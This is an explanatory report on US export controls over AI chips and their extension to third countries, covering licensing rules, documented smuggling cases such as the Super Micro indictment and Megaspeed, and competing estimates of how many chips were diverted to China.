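# Extending controls on AI chips and models to third countries that might pass them on

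## How do US controls follow an AI chip abroad?

The United States restricts the sale of its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and some other countries. Most other buyers can get them, and a buyer in Singapore or Dubai can resell a chip, ship it onward or rent it out over the internet to someone the American seller was not allowed to supply directly. Diversion means moving a controlled item to a user, place or use that the rules forbid, after a sale that looked permitted. To stop it, US officials have extended their controls to third countries, which neither export the technology nor are the target of the restrictions, and which include some American allies. Whether this extension is reasonable depends partly on how the controls work.

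### Chips, data centres and why numbers matter

An AI chip is a processor that does an enormous number of simple calculations at once, each multiplying two numbers and adding a third. AI models consist of billions of stored numbers, called weights. Training a model adjusts those weights using huge amounts of data, and running it uses the finished weights to answer requests. Both rely on the same multiplying and adding. An AI data centre is a building full of servers that hold these chips, often eight to a server, with fast links that let thousands of chips work on a single job.

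Training a large model takes thousands of linked chips because a single chip is far too slow. Suppose a training run takes 10^26 operations. The H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so one H100 would need 10^11 seconds, or more than 3,000 years. At the same theoretical speed, 25,000 of them would finish in under seven weeks. In practice they would take perhaps two or three times as long, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Tens of thousands of diverted chips could therefore train a large new model in a useful time, while a few dozen could only run a finished one.

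The US government needs a number that tells it which chips to worry about. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), or BIS, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The 2 is there because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion such steps per second on 8-bit numbers, or 1,979 trillion operations, and 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, so the answer comes out the same. (Nvidia also advertises an 8-bit speed twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip many zeros. BIS does not count it.)

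A TPP of 4,800 is enough to put a data-centre chip under the strictest control, and the H100 has more than three times that. Buyers could get around a limit on single chips by buying more and smaller ones, so BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 still falls under the strictest control if its density reaches 5.92. If an H100, which measures 814 square millimetres, were cut into quarters, each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would be about 19, so it would still be controlled.

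### Licences, and what triggers them

The controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. A licence requirement obliges a seller to get permission from BIS before sending a given item to a given place or buyer. A licence review policy sets whether officials presume approval, presume denial, or decide case by case. A licence exception lets the seller skip the application if the sale meets listed conditions. In 2023, for instance, BIS created an exception for weaker data-centre chips and for some powerful chips not meant for data centres. A seller could send them even to China after notifying BIS and waiting up to 25 days for an objection.

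The US can loosen its licensing policy for a chip while still requiring a licence. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published that January, moved Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau, along with similar and weaker chips. Sellers still needed a licence and had to meet several conditions, including that shipments of a product to China and Macau not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. The softer policy covered only exports from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for H200s shipped to China from other countries, such as Malaysia, and for those going to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

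What triggers the requirement may be the destination, the buyer or the use, and a single sale can involve all three.

Destination controls work from lists of countries. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise US concerns about national security and missile technology respectively; Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are in D:4. The chip licence requirement at first covered only China and Macau. In October 2023 BIS extended it to all three groups, except for members that also belong to the more trusted groups A:5 and A:6, and gave diversion through third countries as a reason. Applications for D:5 and Macau faced a presumption of denial, while applications for the other countries had a presumption of approval unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had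 its headquarters in D:5 or Macau.

Buyer controls apply regardless of where the chip is going. BIS had learned from press reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It responded, also in October 2023, with a licence requirement for advanced chips bound for any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, wherever the company operates. The requirement covers, for example, chips for a Chinese cloud firm's data centre in Frankfurt.

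A control on use depends on what the chip will do. The 2022 rules included one for supercomputers in China. BIS added the newest one in the interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies, among others. The rule is aimed at remote access, which means using chips over a network, usually by renting them, without possessing them. A customer in Beijing who rents time on a server in Malaysia never receives a chip, so rules about who may receive one do not clearly apply to that customer. BIS had asked cloud companies for advice on this problem in 2023.

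### After the sale

A chip of US origin stays under the EAR after it leaves the United States, "regardless of how many times it is reexported, transferred, or sold", according to BIS guidance for companies outside the United States. The guidance explains that a shipment from one foreign country to another is a reexport. If the chip stays in one foreign country but gets a new user or a new use, that is an in-country transfer under *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*. Either can need a licence, just as an export can. Whoever moves the chip is responsible for complying, whether that is Nvidia or a Malaysian distributor, and BIS can punish a breach with civil penalties or by cutting the offender off from American exports.

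Controls based only on US origin would miss most advanced AI chips, including the H100, because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule, in *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, closes this gap by applying the EAR to items made abroad that meet two conditions.

1. The product condition has two halves. The item must be of a listed kind, such as a chip above the performance thresholds. It must also be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or else come from a plant where some essential piece of equipment is itself the direct product of such technology. Testing equipment counts.
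2. The destination condition, as BIS wrote it in 2023, required "knowledge" that the item was going to a country in the three D groups (with the same omissions as before), or to a company anywhere with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability.

The product condition is very wide. Almost every advanced chip plant in the world uses American machines, so a chip that European engineers designed without American help and that TSMC manufactured would normally meet it. BIS later made the destination condition worldwide, and the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the November 2026 rule keeps it worldwide.

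A different test applies to foreign products that contain American parts. The EAR exempts those whose share of controlled US content falls below a *de minimis* threshold, which the Bureau of Industry and Security says is usually 10 per cent of the product's value for any destination. Controlled content means parts that would need a licence if sent to the same destination on their own. Until March 1987 there was no threshold, and any American content brought a foreign product under the rules (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008). The threshold gives little protection to someone who builds AI servers abroad, since the chips account for most of a server's price, and Morrison Foerster adds that it gives none under the new data-centre control.

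A chip can be subject to the EAR without every sale of it needing a licence, and this causes much of the trouble with third countries. Suppose that, under the rules of late 2026, TSMC makes an H100 in Taiwan, a distributor in Germany buys it, and a German data centre installs it and later sells it to another local firm, which sells it to a broker in Shenzhen. US law applies to every step because the foreign direct product rule now has worldwide scope. But only the last step needs a licence, which BIS would presumably refuse, as long as none of the German companies has a Chinese parent, the data centre doesn't rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers, and nobody before the last seller knows where the chip will end up. The system therefore relies on the last seller to apply, although that seller has the least reason to do so. This is the practical case for requiring a licence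 earlier in the chain, when the seller is a large company with a reputation to protect, but such wider controls also affect many buyers who never meant to divert anything.

### How the rules grew, and what they are for

BIS imposed the first controls in October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which covered advanced chips for China and supercomputers there. In October 2023 it revised the thresholds and extended the controls to more countries and to Chinese-owned companies everywhere. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. In May 2025, under President Trump and after protests from industry and American partners and allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally rescinded the rule, introduced the control on remote access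 and added a licence requirement for five countries with a high risk of diversion.

The stated purpose has been military throughout. In the 2022 rule BIS pointed to China's defence modernisation and its policy of "military-civil fusion", which puts civilian technology at the service of the armed forces. A year later BIS spelled out the link to chips: advanced chips train advanced models, and those models can improve the design of weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and support surveillance. The November 2026 rule adds cyber-espionage and disinformation. Its immediate aim, in the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop buyers getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.)

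Outsiders read the purpose more broadly. Morrison Foerster describes a long effort to keep Chinese companies from the computing power they need for frontier AI, both military and civilian, in a contest that is economic as well as military. The wording of the rules partly supports both readings. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users, from the remote-access control because it sees no comparable threat in them. But the buyer control depends on where a company has its headquarters, so it covers Chinese firms that make translation software as well as those that make missiles. BIS would reply that a general-purpose chip can be used for either. The choice of reading affects what counts as success and how much inconvenience to everyone else the goal can justify.

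### Four tests of "reasonable"

A control on third countries can do well by one standard and badly by another. For example, requiring a licence for every large chip sale in a country helps officials see where chips go, but it also delays purchases by a local university with no connection to China.

1. Does the control reduce what the adversary obtains? The comparison is with what China would have had otherwise, once its buyers have turned to other routes, other chips and rented computing power. A count of blocked shipments does not settle this. BIS itself found, within a year of the 2022 rule, that chips outside its thresholds could train models nearly as well as those inside them.

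2. Can anyone enforce it? A duty that depends on what a seller knows is only as good as the seller's means of finding out, and the rules are hard going even for the willing. One company told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 version. BIS disagreed, but simplified its calculations anyway.

3. Is the cost to bystanders in proportion? Paperwork is the easy part to count: BIS expected the 2022 controls to bring 1,700 extra licence applications a year, and fewer came. That figure misses the firms that never applied. Companies warned BIS that cautious businesses would "over-comply" by giving up lawful trade, and that foreign manufacturers might design American parts out of their products.

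4. Do host countries have grounds to accept it? The foreign direct product rule can govern a chip made in Taiwan and installed in Malaysia without the agreement of either government. A host might still have good reason to go along, such as a security interest of its own, a say in the terms or dependable access to chips in return. Fear of punishment is another matter. In November 2026 BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new licence requirements, which may well secure obedience but gives a government little to tell its own citizens about why the rule is fair.

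## How do restricted chips reach China through third countries, and how many do?

A diverted chip usually starts out in an ordinary sale. Nvidia, which has an estimated 80 to 95 per cent of the AI chip market, typically sells its chips to server makers such as Super Micro and Dell. These companies sell servers containing the chips to cloud providers and AI laboratories, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how smugglers enter this supply chain. The routes differ mainly in how many chips they can carry and how convincing a cover story they need.

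### Resellers, front companies and data centres

The cheapest route is resale. A shell company (one with no real business of its own) buys a modest number of servers from a distributor in Malaysia, Singapore or another third country and ships them on, often under a false label. Sellers in China told reporters of consignments marked as tea or toys. People in the trade told the Financial Times that merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often sent servers to Hong Kong first and then to Shenzhen. Anyone can set up a shell company online within hours or days for a few thousand dollars, but investigators may need years to uncover what it did. Every extra owner makes it harder for the original seller to know where the goods went. Grunewald and Fist argue that US law gives the seller little reason to care where they go, since an exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful breach.

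Large orders attract questions, so the buyer needs a front company that looks like a real customer and will sign a false statement about who will use the chips. Grunewald and Fist retell an example from The Information, a technology news site, in which a company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a Malaysian company with its own website and email address. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre where the chips could sit in case Nvidia's staff came to look. An order of that size triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, according to the account quoted in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Some weeks later the chips left for China.

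A working cloud company is an even better cover. It can order tens of thousands of chips directly from a server maker or Nvidia, install some for genuine customers and send the rest to China. Demand for cloud computing in South-East Asia is growing, so the orders look plausible. Grunewald and Fist suppose that such a firm might have to keep up to half of its chips, because a data centre would look odd if it used hardly any electricity and its operator never requested repairs.

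(The estimates below count only chips that physically enter China, so they leave out remote access, which the rules generally allowed for years.)

Chinese buyers go to this effort because restricted chips perform much better than the alternatives. Grunewald and Fist estimate that in mid-2025 the best banned chip was about seven times as powerful for training as the best one Nvidia could legally sell to China, and two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese chip. Of 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips.

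### The Super Micro indictment

The largest case so far became public on 19 March 2026, when prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Super Micro, a Californian server maker. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

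The US Department of Justice describes the alleged scheme in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, its announcement of the charges. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a South-East Asian firm, called Company-1 in the indictment, what to order from Super Micro. False documents presented Company-1 as the end user. Super Micro shipped the servers, many assembled in the United States, to its facilities in Taiwan and from there to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

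Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Their only figure for the servers that reached China covers late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went there. The indictment alleges, in a passage that Epoch AI quotes, that "most" of what Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction ended up in China. If so, the diverted servers were worth more than $1.25 billion, but nobody has published an exact total.

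Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases, so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, a surveillance camera filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies.

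If the charges hold up, they count against the idea that big manufacturers at the start of the chain will take more care than the last seller. Super Micro had a compliance department, and one of the company's founders was among the people accused of getting around it.

Of the three defendants, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw pleaded not guilty in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*), and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea makes it hard to doubt that some such scheme existed, but it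 doesn't establish Liaw's part in it or the full $2.5 billion.

Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive has argued that the three men deceived the company, and in August 2026 the company said that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. That same month, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents to cover up illegal exports of AI servers to China. The nine include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

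Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company with a key role in Thailand's national AI effort, and named the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of several final customers. Quartz (2026) notes that US authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denies any business relationship with Super Micro or OBON and says that its data centres have never used banned Nvidia chips.

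### The Singapore server cases

Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip-off that servers, possibly containing Nvidia chips, had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and perhaps onward. On 26 February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The first three charges came the next day. By November 2026 the authorities had charged five people and six companies.

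The accusations concern false statements about the end user. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) describes the charges as of July 2026. Three officers of the Aperia Group, a set of Singaporean technology companies, allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that one of the group's companies would be the end user of the servers it was buying. Li Ming, who controlled the company Luxuriate Your Life, is accused in separate charges of telling Super Micro in November 2023 that his firm would keep its servers and lease them to others. The Edge Singapore reports that Aperia denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating.

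Singapore's prosecutors valued the transactions at $390 million in 2025. Epoch AI attributes about $250 million of that to Aperia and $140 million to Li. Police allege that Aperia's chief executive put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a bungalow worth S$55 million.

The newest charges concern alleged buyers of Aperia International's servers. On 13 November 2026, Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two other companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, received 41 charges, one for each purchase. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), the two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia, and police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the benefits of Aperia's fraud. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) dates the purchases from May 2024 to February 2025. If each server held eight chips, the 917 servers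 contained about 7,300, which is reasonably consistent with the 10,000 or so that Epoch AI attributes to Aperia as a whole. If the police are right, Aperia, the supposed end user, was reselling servers roughly once a week.

None of these charges depends on a chip having reached China. They concern lying to suppliers and obtaining money and goods by lying, which are offences in Singapore regardless of American export law. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that the servers went to Malaysia and most likely contained items subject to US export controls, but a conviction would not establish where they are now. Treating the full $390 million as chips smuggled to China therefore requires an assumption that the Singaporean courts may never examine.

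Some American critics point to a much larger figure, Singapore's share of Nvidia's billings, but it is poor evidence of smuggling through Singapore because it records where customers are invoiced, not where chips are delivered. That share was 22 per cent in one quarter, second only to the United States, according to *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026). Grunewald and Fist cite 18 per cent for 2024 and argue that a region with so few AI companies could hardly use so many chips, so a fair number must have been meant for China. A Singaporean minister told parliament in February 2025 that products physically delivered to the country made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Companies billed the rest through Singapore, as multinationals often do, while the goods went elsewhere. The billing figure doesn't show where they went, so it isn't evidence against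 smuggling through Singapore's neighbours either.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2023 with data centres in Malaysia, is the leading suspected example of a firm that ordered more chips than it installed. It first came under suspicion in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the United States opened a criminal inquiry.

Epoch AI's figures come from a Bloomberg investigation. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 chips. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, most of them apparently from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

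A gap of 50,000 chips is a strong reason to ask questions, but it is weaker evidence than an indictment. Some of the chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit, or Megaspeed could have sold them to a buyer allowed to have them. Epoch AI's model therefore includes the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

Two of the third countries involved, Singapore and Malaysia, are running their own investigations. AsiaOne reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry said in November 2026 that one of the people who then controlled Megaspeed was among those under investigation for possible offences there. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia is examining whether hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary later left the country, and that the company has announced an audit of its inventory.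 That audit could settle more than most court cases would, since every server has a serial number and auditors can check whether it is still in the building.

### From known cases to a total: the CNAS estimate

Every estimate of the total number of chips smuggled into China extrapolates from known cases. In October 2023, when there was little evidence, Grunewald and Fist estimated a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if they made a concerted effort. By June 2025, their central estimate for 2024 was around 140,000.

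They used a Monte Carlo simulation. The method suits a quantity that depends on several unknowns: the researcher gives each unknown a plausible range, a computer draws a random value from every range and works out the result, and after many thousands of draws the results form a distribution with a middle and two tails. Their model has two parts. The first covers small sellers:

chips smuggled in a year = number of sellers × chips per seller in a year

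The Wall Street Journal found about 70 distributors in China openly advertising banned Nvidia chips and had been in direct contact with 25 of them. Starting from that count, the simulation uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. For ranges this wide, the natural midpoint is the geometric mean, the square root of the lower end times the upper end. The midpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips per seller a year, or about 118,000 chips a year in total, which is close to the published median.

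The second part covers cloud companies acting as fronts. Grunewald and Fist assumed that there were between one and ten of them, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 per cent. One such firm could divert more chips than dozens of small sellers. But they gave only a 20 per cent chance that this route operated on a large scale in 2024, alongside the small sellers. They gave 75 per cent to small sellers alone and 5 per cent to the possibility that the whole framework was wrong. The resulting 90 per cent range is about 20,000 to 800,000 chips.

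Grunewald and Fist's estimate depends almost entirely on how many chips each seller is assumed to sell. When they averaged the news reports, they got roughly 200 chips per seller per year, the bottom of the range they then used. With 75 sellers, that rate gives a total of about 15,000 chips, far below their median estimate of 140,000. They went higher because reporters had found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because a few big dealers can account for most of a market. Still, the median is based more on a judgement about unseen big dealers than on counted sales.

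As a check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for single cards. Some sellers stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be nearly 100,000 chips. The researchers call the data patchy and probably unreliable, because some listings must be fake and the largest deals would never appear on a public website. A Chinese start-up founder told the Financial Times that there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country, which is a similar figure but only one person's estimate.

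Another reason the estimate could be too high is that, as Grunewald and Fist acknowledge, they modelled the ways smuggling could succeed and gave less thought to how it could fail. The estimate could be too low if cloud fronts were already very active in 2024, which seems more likely now that the Super Micro charges and the questions about Megaspeed have surfaced.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI published a larger estimate in April 2026. It covers 2024 and 2025 together and is measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. The unit affects the total because smugglers have moved on to newer chips. For example, Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips equal about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

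The study estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways, by counting those that leave the legal market and those that are sold to buyers in China, because every smuggled chip must do both. For the first count, Epoch AI added up every publicly reported case it could find, except those in which the diversion was known to have failed. The total is about 282,000 H100-equivalents, which the study rounds to "nearly 300,000".

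Epoch AI says this sum of known cases is neither a ceiling nor a floor, so it should not be quoted as a proven minimum. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of it: Super Micro, with about 141,000 chips, and Megaspeed, with about 111,000. The Super Micro figure counts the whole $2.5 billion, although prosecutors have specified only $510 million as reaching China. The Megaspeed figure counts chips that are missing, and without it the total falls to about 171,000. The case of a firm called Hao Global, where a plea deal supports the claim that the chips reached China, contributes only 1,776.

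To get from known cases to all cases, the model makes two corrections that pull in opposite directions. It shrinks the total because some allegations are false or exaggerated, with a central guess that 80 per cent of what is alleged is accurate. Then it enlarges the total because most smuggling presumably stays hidden, with a central guess that about a quarter comes to light. Applied crudely to 282,000, these corrections would give

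282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000

The model's actual median on this side is about 530,000, partly because the model also discounts individual cases. For example, it counts between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Super Micro sales.

The estimate depends most on the detection rate. Epoch AI based it on research into other offences, which suggests that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may resemble these, as it leaves invoices and bank transfers behind, and one arrest can expose years of earlier deals. But nobody has measured its detection rate, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent possible. A rate of 10 per cent gives an estimate eight times as high as a rate of 80 per cent. Dividing by any single rate also ignores that big schemes are probably easier to discover than small ones. If Super Micro and Megaspeed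 were the largest cases, there may not be three more of each size still hidden, in which case the estimate is too high.

To estimate smuggling from the buying end, Epoch AI used the CNAS method of multiplying the number of sellers by the sales of each, and extended it to 2025. It allowed for much bigger dealers between April and July of that year, when Washington was also blocking the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits for China. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion worth of AI chips entered China in those months, and that one dealer sold almost $400 million worth. Epoch AI then scaled up the result, assuming that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom a journalist could find. The median estimate from the buying end is about 700,000.

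The headline estimate, a weighted average of the two sides, is a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median in actual chips is about 466,000. The combined range is narrower than either side's own range, which went as low as 180,000 for the leaving side and as high as 2.3 million for the buying side.

That narrowing isn't fully justified, because the two sides aren't quite independent. They rest on much of the same journalism, and several cases appear in both lists. The servers that the Financial Times found on sale in China in mid-2025 may include some of those in the Super Micro indictment, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Comparisons between studies have the same problem. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by projecting forward from the CNAS number for 2024.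 The agreement among three estimates is weaker confirmation than it appears, because all three draw on the few dozen sellers and handful of large deals that reporters found in 2024.

| Estimate | Period | Chips (median) | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
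| Zakaria | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1,289,000 |

Epoch AI's figures for the two years suggest that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds, while their total computing power tripled because buyers had switched to Blackwell chips. Since the figures end in December 2025, prosecutors have disrupted several large operations and Washington has softened its policy on the H200. Both changes might have reduced smuggling, but there is no comparable estimate for 2026.

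### How much of China's computing power is that?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. The study equates the known smuggling cases, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, with about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself, which implies roughly 1.2 million from those sources. Adding the 660,000 gives a total of 1.86 million, of which the smuggled share is 35 per cent. That share is about 19 per cent at the low end of the range and about 57 per cent at the high end, where smuggling would be China's main source of AI computing power.

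Grunewald and Fist estimated a much lower share for 2024. Their median estimate is that smuggled chips made up 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year and 6 per cent of its capacity for running finished models, with ranges that go up to 40 and 30 per cent. Their share is lower partly because they compared the smuggled chips with a larger legal supply, which included a million Nvidia H20s and the 750,000 to 1.1 million AI chips that the Chinese company Huawei could assemble from parts TSMC had already made for it.

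The amounts are modest on a world scale. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3 per cent of all AI computing power, comparable to what the American company xAI had at the end of 2025. It also matters whether the chips are concentrated or scattered. A total of 660,000 H100-equivalents would fill 26 clusters of 25,000, each big enough to train a large model in a few months. But dealers told the New York Times of orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, and chips scattered across hundreds of small firms can't work together on one training run. A channel like the alleged Super Micro scheme, with some 80,000 chips, is therefore a greater concern than the same number of chips in small lots. A rule aimed at large orders also has the best chance of catching that kind of channel.

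### The gap in the trade records

In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records, which don't depend on journalists or prosecutors. Chinese customs had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The two figures should describe the same goods, but they differ by $3.2 billion.

Smuggling would explain this. A firm that sends restricted servers from Malaysia to China has a strong reason to hide this from Malaysian customs, because an honest declaration might reach American investigators. Chinese law does not forbid trade in chips that the United States has restricted, so the importer has much less to fear and would declare the servers honestly.

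Honest trade can also create a gap between import and export records. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. China can therefore record a server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records it as an export to Hong Kong. Import values normally include freight and insurance, and the two customs services may classify the same machine differently. Many of the servers could also contain only ordinary processors, which anyone may sell to China, rather than AI chips. All of this would make the gap overstate diversion. But the gap also misses hardware falsely declared as other goods, such as tea or toys, and anything that reached China through other countries.

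If the whole $3.2 billion was spent on servers like those in the Super Micro case, at the same price, it would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's conversion for that case. If Chinese buyers paid black-market prices, which Epoch AI says can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's, it would have bought only 90,000 to 120,000. These figures are roughly 14% to 27% of the 660,000, a substantial share for a single country, so the trade records are consistent with the larger estimates but don't prove them. The records are most useful as a lead, because customs officers in both countries hold the individual declarations behind the totals.

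### What Nvidia says

For a long time Nvidia disputed that much smuggling took place. It responded to reports of smuggling by saying that it insists on customers and partners obeying all export controls, and that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. Nvidia had a financial interest in the answer. Grunewald and Fist note that rampant smuggling could lead BIS to extend the ban to the countries that chips pass through, which would cost Nvidia lawful sales.

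Huang has since changed his position, testifying at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, and a Justice Department official said that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. Nvidia's remaining defence is that it cannot see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorised channels. This is reasonable for a server that has passed through three resellers, but less convincing for a direct customer like Megaspeed, where Nvidia was able to compare what had arrived with what was on the racks.

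## What conditions has the US set for hosting AI data centres abroad?

A large data centre is easier to monitor than a chain of resellers because it has a fixed location and a record of electricity use. Its owner will probably also want more chips later, so US officials can demand commitments before the first shipment and stop later ones if the owner breaks them. Officials began by vetting individual sites in 2024, then wrote limits for almost every country, and since May 2025 have mostly negotiated with one government at a time.

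### Vetting one data centre at a time

By 2024 a buyer in Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates (UAE) needed a licence for advanced chips, and one expanding a data centre in stages would have had to apply repeatedly. BIS could already approve manufacturers in China and India as validated end users, which allowed them to receive controlled items without a licence for each shipment. In October 2024 BIS offered the same status to data centres, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. Data centres could apply from any country where the chips needed a licence, except the arms-embargoed countries in D:5.

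To apply, an owner had to list its current and potential customers, disclose its dealings with armed forces, governments and organisations on US blacklists, and explain how much computing power each kind of use would need. It also had to describe its security, staff access and network design, and show how it would keep Chinese equipment out of the data centre. A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments would then decide, and BIS would attach conditions to suit the site, such as a cap on the computing power the owner could supply to customers from countries of concern.

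Approved data centres had to report to BIS twice a year on which chips they held, who their customers were and what those customers were doing. They had to let US officials inspect the site, and they could not hand chips to another company, even in the same country, without separate permission.

The host government also had to give the Commerce and State departments assurances that the technology would be safe and secure in its country. The committee would also consider how good the country's own export controls were.

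The programme was demanding, but it appealed only to companies that already needed a licence, and BIS expected about ten applications. Malaysia was not among the destinations that required a licence, so a cloud company there without a Chinese parent could buy 50,000 chips without filing an inventory.

### The Diffusion Rule's country groups

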